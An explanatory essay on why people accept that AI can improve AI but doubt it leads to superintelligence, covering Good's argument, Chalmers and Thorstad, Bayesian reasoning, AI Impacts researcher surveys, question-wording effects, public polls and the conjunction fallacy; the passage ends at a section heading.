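# How people judge the credibility of claims about intelligence far beyond humans

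## The two claims and the terms for judging them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The best-known argument for expecting it makes two claims: that AI can help build better AI, and that this process would eventually produce superintelligence. Many people accept the first claim but doubt the second.

The usual form of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion"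 and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later quotations sometimes leave out the condition. The philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010), while the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The condition bears on whether the explosion would go well for people. Someone who thinks nobody could control such a machine has a reason to fear the end state, but not yet a reason to disbelieve in it.

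Good's argument takes three sentences and contains, or soon leads to, five separate claims:

1. AI systems can help design AI systems.
2. The gains feed back, so that an improved system is better at making the next improvement.
3. The process continues for long enough.
4. It ends at a level far above the human one.
5. It happens soon.

Claims 1 and 2 make up the mechanism claim. Claim 4 is the end-state claim, and the argument needs claim 3 to connect the two. Claim 5 concerns only dates. Good also made a prediction about dates when he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, a line that Vinge also quotes. The century ended without one, so his date was wrong, but the other four claims are largely unaffected. Chalmers, however, thinks AI's long run of failed optimistic predictions should make people reassess their prior beliefs more generally.

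### Where a person can stop

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that already far surpasses every human. Many doubters think nobody will reach that level, so they can reject his premise without considering whether an explosion would follow. His earlier version, from 1959, required less. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes him as asking only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one.

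Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is far beyond that. Each step up needs its own premise. Chalmers supports the premise for the step from AI+ to AI++ with Good's reasoning, which assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis.

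He also describes how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Each system designs a better one than its predecessor could, but the total gain levels off at about 21% above the starting point. AI keeps improving AI forever without reaching superintelligence, so a person can accept the mechanism claim and reject the end-state claim without contradiction. "Long enough" in claim 3 must therefore also require that the gains stay large enough to add up to superintelligence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" partly on this ground, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion.

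Sceptics differ in how much of the two claims they accept. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts claim 1 and a modest form of claim 2. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. He grants that some of these changes can also improve later changes, but he denies that such systems come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares them with the attempts of chemists to build a living cell, who have made many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

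The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a working whole from working parts, but it fits AI research imperfectly. Chemists have no living cell that they made themselves to start from. AI research already runs, with people doing whatever the machines cannot, so a company can hand over one task at a time while the research continues. Klainerman's doubt still applies to whether the company can hand over the last few tasks.

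The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts more of the argument before objecting. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may meaningfully approach the human level, but he disputes claim 3. He argues that a period of accelerating growth, even when real, is poor evidence that the acceleration will last through many orders of magnitude. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one famous model of the period projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad does not object to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

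Conversely, someone can expect superintelligence but doubt the loop. Chalmers argues that if a learning algorithm produced a human-level AI, people could probably surpass the human level without the AI's help by improving the algorithm and extending the training. He also mentions enhancing human brains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites recent analyses in which larger scale, new paradigms and collectives of AI systems operate alongside recursive improvement on the way to superintelligence. A person who trusts the other routes might well reject claim 2 and keep claim 4, perhaps with a later date.

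Chalmers adds another qualification, that his conclusion holds "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. This explains some apparent disagreement. A person who says that superintelligence will never come may accept every technical step of the argument and only be predicting that governments will forbid it.

### What the three main terms cover

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI, and the improved AI is then better at making the next improvement. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a combination of people, AI agents and automated tests can qualify if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A single program that rewrites its own code is not required. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it does not qualify because people designed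 its learning framework, which stayed fixed as its play improved.

Usage varies a good deal around this definition of recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues complain that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the dawn of humanity, and that others reserve it for full automation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so a person can believe in recursive self-improvement under its definition without taking any view on where it ends.

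An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Here the differences between authors matter more, because some of them build the end state into the term and others leave it out:

- *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for a scenario in which AI systems become capable of recursively improving their own capabilities. This is close to the mechanism claim alone.
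- Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They specify a pace and no final level.
- Chalmers, in his later reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, means a rapid increase all the way to superintelligence.
- Cunningham and colleagues mean, strictly, that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

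Two researchers may therefore expect the same future even if one says an intelligence explosion is likely and the other says it isn't. AI researchers also disagree considerably about what will happen, and disagreement over what the term means makes that division harder to interpret.

The definition of superintelligence is less firm than it sounds, because "far exceeds" needs a scale. Chalmers suggests a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and Thorstad cites two advocates who ask for two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. Nobody has a way to measure either. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that growth that looks exponential on one measure of intelligence can look linear on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers would, if need be,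 drop the single measure and speak of particular capacities, such as the capacity to program or to reason about some subject. The argument then needs one capacity that amplifies itself and a correlation between that capacity and the others people care about. That correlation can also be doubted, since a system could improve greatly at designing AI and much less at everything else.

### Possible, plausible, probable, credible

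People use these four words almost interchangeably in everyday talk, and many arguments about superintelligence arise because one side thinks the other is making a stronger claim than it intended.

A claim is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if it has a reasonable probability before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. This follows Thorstad, who equates "implausible" with a low prior probability. A claim is probable if it is more likely than not given the evidence. It is credible if the evidence and testimony for it are good enough that a reasonable person would give it real weight, even if its probability is well below one half. A forecast of a 20% chance of flooding is credible when it comes from a competent weather service, even though the flood is improbable.

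Chan and colleagues and Thorstad disagree less than they appear to once their terms are kept distinct. Chan and colleagues, writing about the acceleration rather than the end state, find a "coherent pathway" to it that is consistent with existing evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed. Thorstad says he has not shown the singularity hypothesis to be physically impossible, but he argues that physical possibility and a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible. They still disagree about how much the evidence should change a person's view, and from what starting point.

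Whether a claim deserves preparation is a separate question from whether it is probable. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon justified early discussion, because the repercussions would be enormous.

### How evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the relation between the starting point and the evidence. In its odds form it reads: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. In symbols, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

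$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a neighbour reports a fox in the garden. Foxes visit on one evening in twenty, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The neighbour would report a fox 80% of the time if there were one and 2% of the time if there were none, for example after seeing a cat in bad light. The likelihood ratio is therefore 40, and the posterior odds are 40 to 19, or a probability of about 68%. If the same neighbour reports a leopard, with a prior of one in a million, the same ratio of 40 leaves the odds at about 1 to 25,000. The listener believes the fox report and dismisses the leopard report while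 treating the neighbour as equally reliable both times.

In these terms, Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence means that a low prior needs a large likelihood ratio to offset it. But a leopard report can have a larger ratio than a fox report, because people mistake cats for foxes far more often than they mistake anything for a leopard. If false leopard reports came on only one evening in 100,000, the ratio would be 80,000 and the probability of a leopard about 7%. How strongly an astonishing claim should move a listener therefore depends on how often people make such claims when they are false, which can't be determined from the strangeness of the claim alone.

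No likelihood ratio can raise a prior of exactly zero. According to Gizmodo, the Bayesian statistician Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data.

Probability also limits what a chain of claims can support. Someone who gives each of the five claims above a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it, should give all five together about 33%. That person accepts every step, thinks the conclusion more likely false than true, and has made no mistake. But the same arithmetic puts pressure on firmer doubters. To get the whole chain down to one in a thousand, a person must give at least one step a probability of about one in four or less, and it is fair to ask which step that is. (The sum covers only a superintelligence that arrives soon and through the loop. Other routes and later dates add to the probability of the end state.)

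### The puzzle

This combination of beliefs is common enough to appear in a single sentence of journalism. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* concedes that the more dramatic stories "may be science fiction" but treats the mechanism, AI that develops better AI, as a serious danger. Why would someone who accepts the mechanism doubt that it could lead to intelligence far beyond humans?

The doubt may be a failure of imagination. In that case, the person objects to no particular step but rejects the conclusion because it resembles nothing familiar, a habit known as the absurdity heuristic. Chalmers suspected something similar among academics, whose resistance he thought might come from the idea's "highly speculative flavor." Thorstad instead holds that the end state is a much stronger claim than the mechanism, and that the doubter has correctly noticed that the evidence for the mechanism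 is not enough to support it.

The two readings predict different behaviour. If imagination is the obstacle, the doubt should shift with wording, vividness and familiarity even when the evidence stays the same. A doubter who has noticed a stronger claim should be able to name the weak step, and should doubt less when the evidence for that step gets stronger. Both can be true of one person, who may hold a defensible probability for a bad reason, so the probability alone doesn't show which of the two produced it.

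## What researchers and the public say about each claim

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and some of its questions come close to the mechanism claim and the end-state claim. Researchers give the end state lower probabilities, but the gap is modest, and much of it depends on how soon the end state is supposed to arrive. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of overtaking them at every task, and a 60% chance that they would within thirty years.

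### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients answered at least one question.

Far fewer people answered the questions that matter here, because each respondent in 2023 got only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. Two of the three tell the respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI research is one of those tasks, so the assumption already grants that AI can help build AI. In slightly shortened form, the three questions are:

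- Assuming HLMI, how likely is it that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement (for example by a factor of ten) within two years? Within thirty years?
- Assuming HLMI, how likely is it that there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years? Within thirty years?
- Some people argue that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. How likely is this argument to be broadly correct?

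*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the median answers from the first three waves. Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each wave.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
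| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The paper's text gives the time horizons for the "vastly better" question as 2 and 20 years, but its results table gives 2 and 30. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses the wording "within thirty years", so the 20 looks like a mistake.

The 60% is a median probability, meaning that half the respondents gave at least 60%, though people often quote these numbers as shares of researchers. The 60% is also conditional on HLMI arriving, which respondents to another part of the survey thought had an even chance of happening by 2047. Combining a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 with a 60% chance of vastly better machines within the following thirty years gives only a 30% chance of both.

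Professionals make this kind of mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs expert forecasts, presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the institute's expert panel, pointed out that the question had asked panelists to predict what share of their fellow panelists would choose that scenario. The institute changed the wording of its report.

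The answers about the intelligence explosion argument are also more divided than the median suggests. In 2023, 29% of respondents called it likely or quite likely, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median would have dropped a category if about ten of the 299 respondents had answered "unlikely" instead of "about even". The argument is only that the loop *could* produce a tenfold acceleration, which ought to be easier to accept than a prediction that it will.

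None of the questions exactly matches either claim. The mechanism claim doesn't specify a speed, but two of these questions ask about a tenfold acceleration. A researcher who expects AI to improve AI, and the gains to feed back and triple the rate of progress, should give a low answer to both. So we can't infer much from the 20% at two years about how many researchers doubt the mechanism.

The questionnaire explains "vastly better than humans at all professions" in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Machines that did every job slightly better than a person for a thousandth of the wage would therefore count, though they wouldn't be superintelligent in the sense used here. Some of the 60% presumably reflects that possibility, but how much is unknown because every version of the question includes price.

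### How steady the answers are, and whose they are

The median answers about what would follow HLMI hardly moved in seven years, even though researchers changed their minds about when it would arrive. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Respondents seem to have treated these systems as strong evidence about when HLMI would arrive, but almost no evidence about what would follow.

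In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for the later steps was close to one. That is a reasonable response, because a chatbot's ability to write good essays is weak evidence of how fast research would go once machines did all of it. The median may also have stayed the same because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 10%, 20% and 80%, which can hide small changes in opinion.

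Experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI within a few decades even before the current boom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040–2050. The experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after that.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), then kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio's account covers dates, risks and policy but gives no results for the three questions about an intelligence explosion, so the comparison here uses only the first three waves.

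Response rates were only 10% to 15%, so the results could depend on who chose to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist perspective. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it, so if such people were also more likely to reply, the risk figures are too high. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so very few people can have quit after seeing the questions. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants.

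The 2024 sample may also distort the results in the opposite direction. The AI Impacts team thinks it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the team draws its list. In the 25 interviews behind *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. A sample with too few company researchers would then understate how much the field believes in explosive growth. Nobody has measured either effect on the explosion questions, so it isn't safe to assume that they cancel out.

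### Why a lower figure for the end state is not by itself a bias

In the table, researchers accept that progress would speed up but are less sure where it would lead. This need not reflect timidity, because superintelligence requires more steps than acceleration does, and each added step lowers the probability of the whole chain. If superintelligence comes through a great acceleration, it comes after the acceleration has begun, so it must be less likely than the acceleration by any given deadline.

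The rule is strict only if there is no other route, such as the extended training by people that Chalmers described. Still, being vastly better at *all* professions is a demanding condition, since a single exception makes it false. Technology could advance ten times faster while machines remained poor at several things unrelated to technology.

The size of the gap can also be checked for consistency. Call the tenfold acceleration within thirty years $M$ and the vastly better machines within thirty years $E$. For one person's probabilities,

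$$P(M)+P(E)-1\;\le\;P(M\text{ and }E)\;\le\;P(E)$$

Someone who holds both medians from 2023, 80% for $M$ and 60% for $E$, must put the probability of both together between 40% and 60%. Dividing by 80% gives a probability of $E$ given $M$ between 50% and 75%. So if this person learned that the acceleration was certain to happen, they would give vastly better machines at least an even chance, which is far from dismissing the end state.

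The two-year figures allow more doubt. They are 20% for the acceleration and 10% for the vastly better machines, so by the same calculation, the chance of such machines given the acceleration could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A person could accept both figures and still think that even a sudden tenfold acceleration would almost never produce such machines within two years.

This person is hypothetical, however. AI Impacts asked different people each question, so the surveys cannot show how many individuals accept one claim and reject the other. Someone would be inconsistent if, for example, they gave the acceleration a 90% probability, gave a 90% probability that it would lead to superintelligence, and then gave superintelligence only 5%, because the first two answers imply at least 81%. A survey could detect this only by asking the same person all three questions.

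Other answers in the survey hint at a specific reason for some of the doubt. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Yet the most direct way for AI to speed up AI research is to add researcher effort and find better algorithms. Anyone who believes that these inputs matter less than cheaper hardware therefore has a specific reason to expect a weak feedback loop.

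This evidence is suggestive at best. Respondents thought all five inputs had mattered substantially. So many of them answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. Halving a workforce is also very different from multiplying it by a thousand, and AI might help make computing cheaper too.

In another part of the survey, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over. Computing and mathematics received the most answers, with 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers therefore often expect work like their own to be among the last to be fully automated. They know that work best, so they may see its difficulties clearly, or they may overlook the difficulties of other people's work. If they are right, people will remain part of the loop for longer than AI's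 progress in other jobs would suggest.

A much smaller survey suggests a wider gap, but its figures are imprecise. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reportedly questioned 103 AI researchers. About 27 of them (26.2%) said that self-improving AI already exists, and about 6 (5.9%) said that superintelligence does. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the first figure would have a margin of error of more than eight percentage points.

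The larger problem is that both questions concern the present. Someone who thinks that the loop has started but superintelligence hasn't arrived may only be saying that one comes before the other, and may expect superintelligence next year or never. The 26.2% also depends on whether respondents used "self-improving" loosely or strictly. Some of those who said that superintelligence already exists probably used that word loosely too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey but emphasises a different result, that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with quite different forecasts can hold that opinion about policy.

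### How far the wording moves the numbers

The gap between the two claims in the AI Impacts surveys is 10 percentage points at two years and 20 at thirty. Seemingly minor changes in wording have produced much larger differences.

Survey respondents gave very different dates for human-level AI depending on how the question defined it. AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others about the "full automation of labour", where machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. In 2023 the forecast was an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. In the next survey wave the dates were 2042 and 2098.

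Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what causes the difference, and they list several candidates:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the question about full automation, respondents consider particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and then try to think of one of the last that machines could take over. Picturing these cases may push the date back.
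- "Occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does.
- Respondents may have thought about when employers would actually adopt the machines, although both questions say "Think feasibility, not adoption".

Some people who write about the survey do make the last misreading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told in the question to ignore deployment.

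The blogger thezvi is less charitable in *AI Impacts Survey*. He asks whether respondents really expect the world to go on as normal for several generations after machines can do everything better than people, including AI research. He suspects that they chose not to think about it very hard. If so, they accepted the capability but forgot to work out what it would change, which is the failure of imagination that some people see behind doubts about superintelligence. The dates alone, 2047 and 2116, can't confirm this, because different respondents gave them and nobody had to defend both.

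AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and reporting a range. By that method, the researchers give a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This wide range shows more of the disagreement than a single year would.

This effect may also apply to the end-state question. HLMI refers to tasks, while the question about vastly better machines refers to professions, and questions about professions tend to get later dates. The word "professions" could therefore explain part of the gap between the acceleration and the end state. The phrase "vastly cheaper" tends to have the opposite effect. Nobody has tested either wording against an alternative, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

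A second effect comes from the form of the answer. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half a set of dates and asked how likely HLMI was by each. Among those who named the year, the even-odds point was 17 years away. Among those who named the probability, it was 34 years away. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. (The movement between surveys is still real. Even the longer of these two estimates was shorter than the combined one of 2022, which was 37 years.)

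Researchers gave probabilities for what would happen by two fixed dates, two and thirty years after HLMI. This format produced the later forecasts for HLMI itself. If it had the same effect here, researchers might well name a shorter interval than the thirty-year answers imply when asked how many years after HLMI they would give vastly better machines an even chance.

The largest effect appeared in a study of the general public. Karger and colleagues (2023), working for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked college graduates how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, using different answer formats. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and that people gave much lower estimates when the question included examples of low-probability events with their odds. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, as between 5% and one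 in 20 million.

Someone who considers an event practically impossible may still write "1%" when asked for a percentage, because it looks like a small number. A list of rare events with their odds shows people how far below 1% a probability can be. But the list may also lower their answers by suggesting that the event in question is similarly rare. The experiment shows that the format greatly affects the answers, but it doesn't show which answer people believed or whether they had a definite number in mind.

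On an ordinary questionnaire, someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance and someone who gives it one in ten million may both write "1%", but they should respond differently to the same evidence. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, the first person should move to about 50%, while the second should move to about one in 100,000 and go on ignoring the possibility.

The experiment was about catastrophe rather than superintelligence, so applying it to the end-state claim is an inference. The effect is probably a bigger problem for answers near zero than for answers like the researchers' 60%. Grace and colleagues also think expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect in their sample.

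Their sample does show a smaller anomaly. In 2023 they asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. They asked another group for the probability that human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The second question specifies how the disaster would come about, which the first leaves open, so its probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%.

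The concerns researchers report also depend on whether the question names them. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment in the 2024 wave, 51% of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%. Portfolio contrasts this with another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The samples and methods differ, and the answers are compatible, since a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and worry more about something that is already happening. But journalists could give opposite impressions of how alarmed the field is, depending on which figure they cite.

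### What polls of the public measure

The polls that attract the most attention are about danger. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become "so advanced" that people would lose control of it.

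Neither question is about whether AI will surpass human intelligence, though the one about control comes closer because it includes the words "so advanced". But people can lose control of something much less intelligent than they are, such as a computer virus that spreads faster than anyone can remove it. A person may also expect AI to destroy humanity because a government or terrorist group uses it to make weapons, which would not require superintelligence.

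People can believe that machines will overtake humans without expecting a catastrophe. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and judge its long-run effects. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A poll on extinction therefore can't replace a poll on whether machines will overtake humans, because its answers also depend on what people expect about control, misuse and how well governments and companies would cope.

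At least 10% of the American sample must have thought a loss of control likely without thinking the destruction of humanity likely. Fewer people endorsed the more extreme outcome, as was the case among researchers, and both patterns are compatible with sound reasoning.

The 53% and the researchers' 5% aren't comparable, because the first is the share of people who chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely" and the second is a median probability. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed numerical meaning, and Karger and colleagues' result suggests that members of the public might give very different numbers for the same worry depending on how they are asked. SmarterArticles notes that 85% of those in the same poll who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and asks how people can fear a technology and go on using it. But chatbot use is weak evidence that the 53% don't mean what they say,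 because a person who thinks AI endangers humanity gains very little safety by giving up a chatbot.

In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked thought that the public's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, however, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the only source of concern.

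Forecasts of ordinary progress better show what the public expects AI to be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts and members of the public the same questions. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them. Experts forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. These questions concern AI far less capable than superintelligence, and a person could expect slow adoption at work and still believe that machines will eventually surpass all humans. But the forecasts are evidence against taking the 53% as a sign that the public has unusually high expectations of AI's abilities.

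## How describing a mechanism makes a forecast seem likely

Someone who accepts the mechanism claim but doubts the end-state claim may be too skeptical of the end state or too easily convinced of the mechanism. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people think an event more likely after hearing how it could come about, even if the account adds other events that would also have to happen. The experiments described below concerned elections, floods, heart attacks and zippers, not AI, so any application of them to Good's three-sentence argument is an inference.

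### Adding a cause to a forecast

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). The second estimate was over three times as high, even though it required more to happen.

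That breaks one of the simplest rules of probability. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;P(A)$$

because every future that contains both an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension. Judging the combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

No individual forecaster broke the rule, since each saw only one version, and it's unclear which estimate was wrong. A forecaster who had never thought of Poland may have learned of a realistic route to a suspension, and should then have raised the estimate for a suspension by any route, which would mean the 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this possibility, since they treat the fallacy as a symptom of a broader tendency to overestimate events that fit a familiar picture, underestimate events that don't, or both.

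In other experiments the same person judged both versions, so this excuse doesn't apply. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr. F. had been picked at random for a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. The researchers then gave 90 people a version in which Mr. F. had had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55. This removed the link between the two facts without changing the probability of either, and the share of wrong answers fell to 29%. About half of the errors therefore seem to have come from the link between age and heart attacks.

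Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together, and the easier judgement raises their estimate for the harder one. Suppose a listener hears that AI will take over AI research and that superintelligence will follow. The listener can easily estimate how likely superintelligence would be if AI did take over the research. If that estimate is 60%, and the chance of AI taking over the research is 50%, then the chance of both is 30%, but a listener influenced by the 60% will give a higher figure.

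Mentioning a cause doesn't always make an event seem much more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause tends to raise the estimate when it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind anyway. In one of their experiments, 171 students ranked the possible results of a police investigation into a Mr. P. by likelihood. Half saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked it above his being a drug addict. The other half saw the statement that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. When the forecasters in Istanbul estimated the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, adding a sharp rise in oil prices raised the average only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller because most people already think of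 prices when they hear of a large fall in consumption.

If the same holds for AI, Good's argument should impress newcomers more than specialists. Most newcomers have not already thought of machines designing their successors. AI researchers probably think of that as soon as anyone mentions superintelligence, so spelling it out should change their estimates very little.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median answer was a 20% chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but about an even chance that the argument that a feedback loop could cause such an acceleration in under five years is right. The conjunction fallacy would produce this pattern, because only the second question supplies a cause. But the second question also allows more time and asks for less certainty, so the higher answer may be reasonable. A cleaner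 test would ask one group how likely superintelligence is by 2060, and another how likely it is that AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives by 2060.

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for the percentage of men who had had heart attacks and the percentage who were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second a higher number. When students first estimated how many men were over 55, the share who made this error fell to 31%. Asking about 100 men instead of percentages lowered it to 25%, and both changes together lowered it to 11%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer emphasized such results and, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, argued that many supposed biases disappear when people reason about frequencies instead of probabilities.

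Counting cases is harder with superintelligence because we can't survey a hundred worlds to see how many develop it. The other correction still works. Before estimating how likely AI is to take over AI research and become superintelligent, a person can write down the chance that it takes over the research at all, then keep the combined estimate below that number.

### Why the first step feels familiar

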